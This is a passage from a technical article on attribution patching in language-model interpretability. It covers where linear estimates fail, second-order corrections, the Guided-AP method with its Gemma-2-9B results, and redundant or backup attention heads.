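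The score can also miss a severe false negative. Suppose the output is σ(x) + 0.001x, and a patch moves x from 12 to 0. The linear estimate is −0.012, but the true change is −0.512. At x = 12 the sigmoid's slope and curvature are both close to zero, so the 0.001x term dominates the estimate and R is only 0.04. Like the estimate, the score uses only derivatives at the starting point, so it cannot detect a bend that occurs entirely between that point and the patched value.

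The score also saves little work if the remedy is a single correction step, because calculating R requires the second-order term, which can simply be added to the estimate. The score is more useful for choosing which components to patch exactly. Zhang and Wang say they obtain the second-order terms for all components from one Hessian-vector product. That product also includes interactions between components, which are irrelevant when only one component is patched, so the shortcut is accurate only if the interactions are small or cancel out.

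Consistency between prompts can't replace an exact test. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, ranked rows of weights in Llama-3.1-8B by how strongly they activate. The rankings from 8 and from 128 text samples had a correlation of 0.994, but setting the lowest-ranked 30% of rows to zero raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average log loss per token) to about 140,000. Removing the lowest-ranked 30% under a less stable, gradient-based ranking raised it only to 98.

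### Learning from a few exact measurements

Each exact patch shows both the true effect and the error of the linear estimate. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use those errors to improve the estimates they have not checked. On GPT-2, they found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error and that the errors of individual components recurred from prompt to prompt.

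For a single prompt, the Guided-AP method first runs 64 exact patches on a sample of components spread evenly across small and large estimates. It adds the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate, then runs another 192 patches on the components with the largest remaining estimates. If five sampled errors were 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50, it would add the median, 0.03. Adding the mean, 0.12, would overcorrect most components.

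They compared this with several alternatives on layers of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B. The table shows the error on the names task as a share of the total true effect.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches for the largest estimates only | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One second-order step for 256 neurons | 1.32% | 19 |
| Five second-order steps for 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
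| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patches for every neuron | 0% | 125 |

Correcting 256 neurons with five second-order steps took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons exactly. In another model, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches. Those products ran one at a time while the patches ran in batches of 16, so better software might reduce the difference. Even so, a second-order correction is worth computing only if it covers many components at once, and interactions between components make that hard. In Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads, a head's combined interactions with the others were typically 77 times as large as its own curvature.

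Across three tasks on Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP had 17% to 26% less error than exact patches alone in the same time. It improves typical accuracy but does little for false negatives. In the example above, an unchecked component with an error of 0.50 would get the same shift of 0.03 as all the others.

A second version learns a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts. It lowered the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% on the names task in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues suspect biased sampling, because this version takes its exact measurements where the linear estimates are largest. On the factual task it measured only 13% to 18% of the heads. It would never measure a head that attribution patching always scores near zero, so it could not correct that head's score.

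### When the exact answer also misses a component

Exact patching tests one component at a time, so it can miss components that substitute for each other, like the eight interchangeable heads that Ji and colleagues found in Pythia-1B. Eswar and colleagues found similar redundancy in refusals. Two attribution methods selected largely different rows of weights, and editing either set made models refuse harmful requests.

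In GPT-2, some backup heads take over when another head stops working. Nanda points out that the linear estimate may still assign high importance to the original head, because the full patch triggers this compensation but the slope at the starting point does not capture it properly. This counts as an error when the estimate is judged against exact patching. But the estimate would be more useful than exact patching to someone trying to find every component that can produce a dangerous behaviour, and patching the suspected heads together would show whether it was right.
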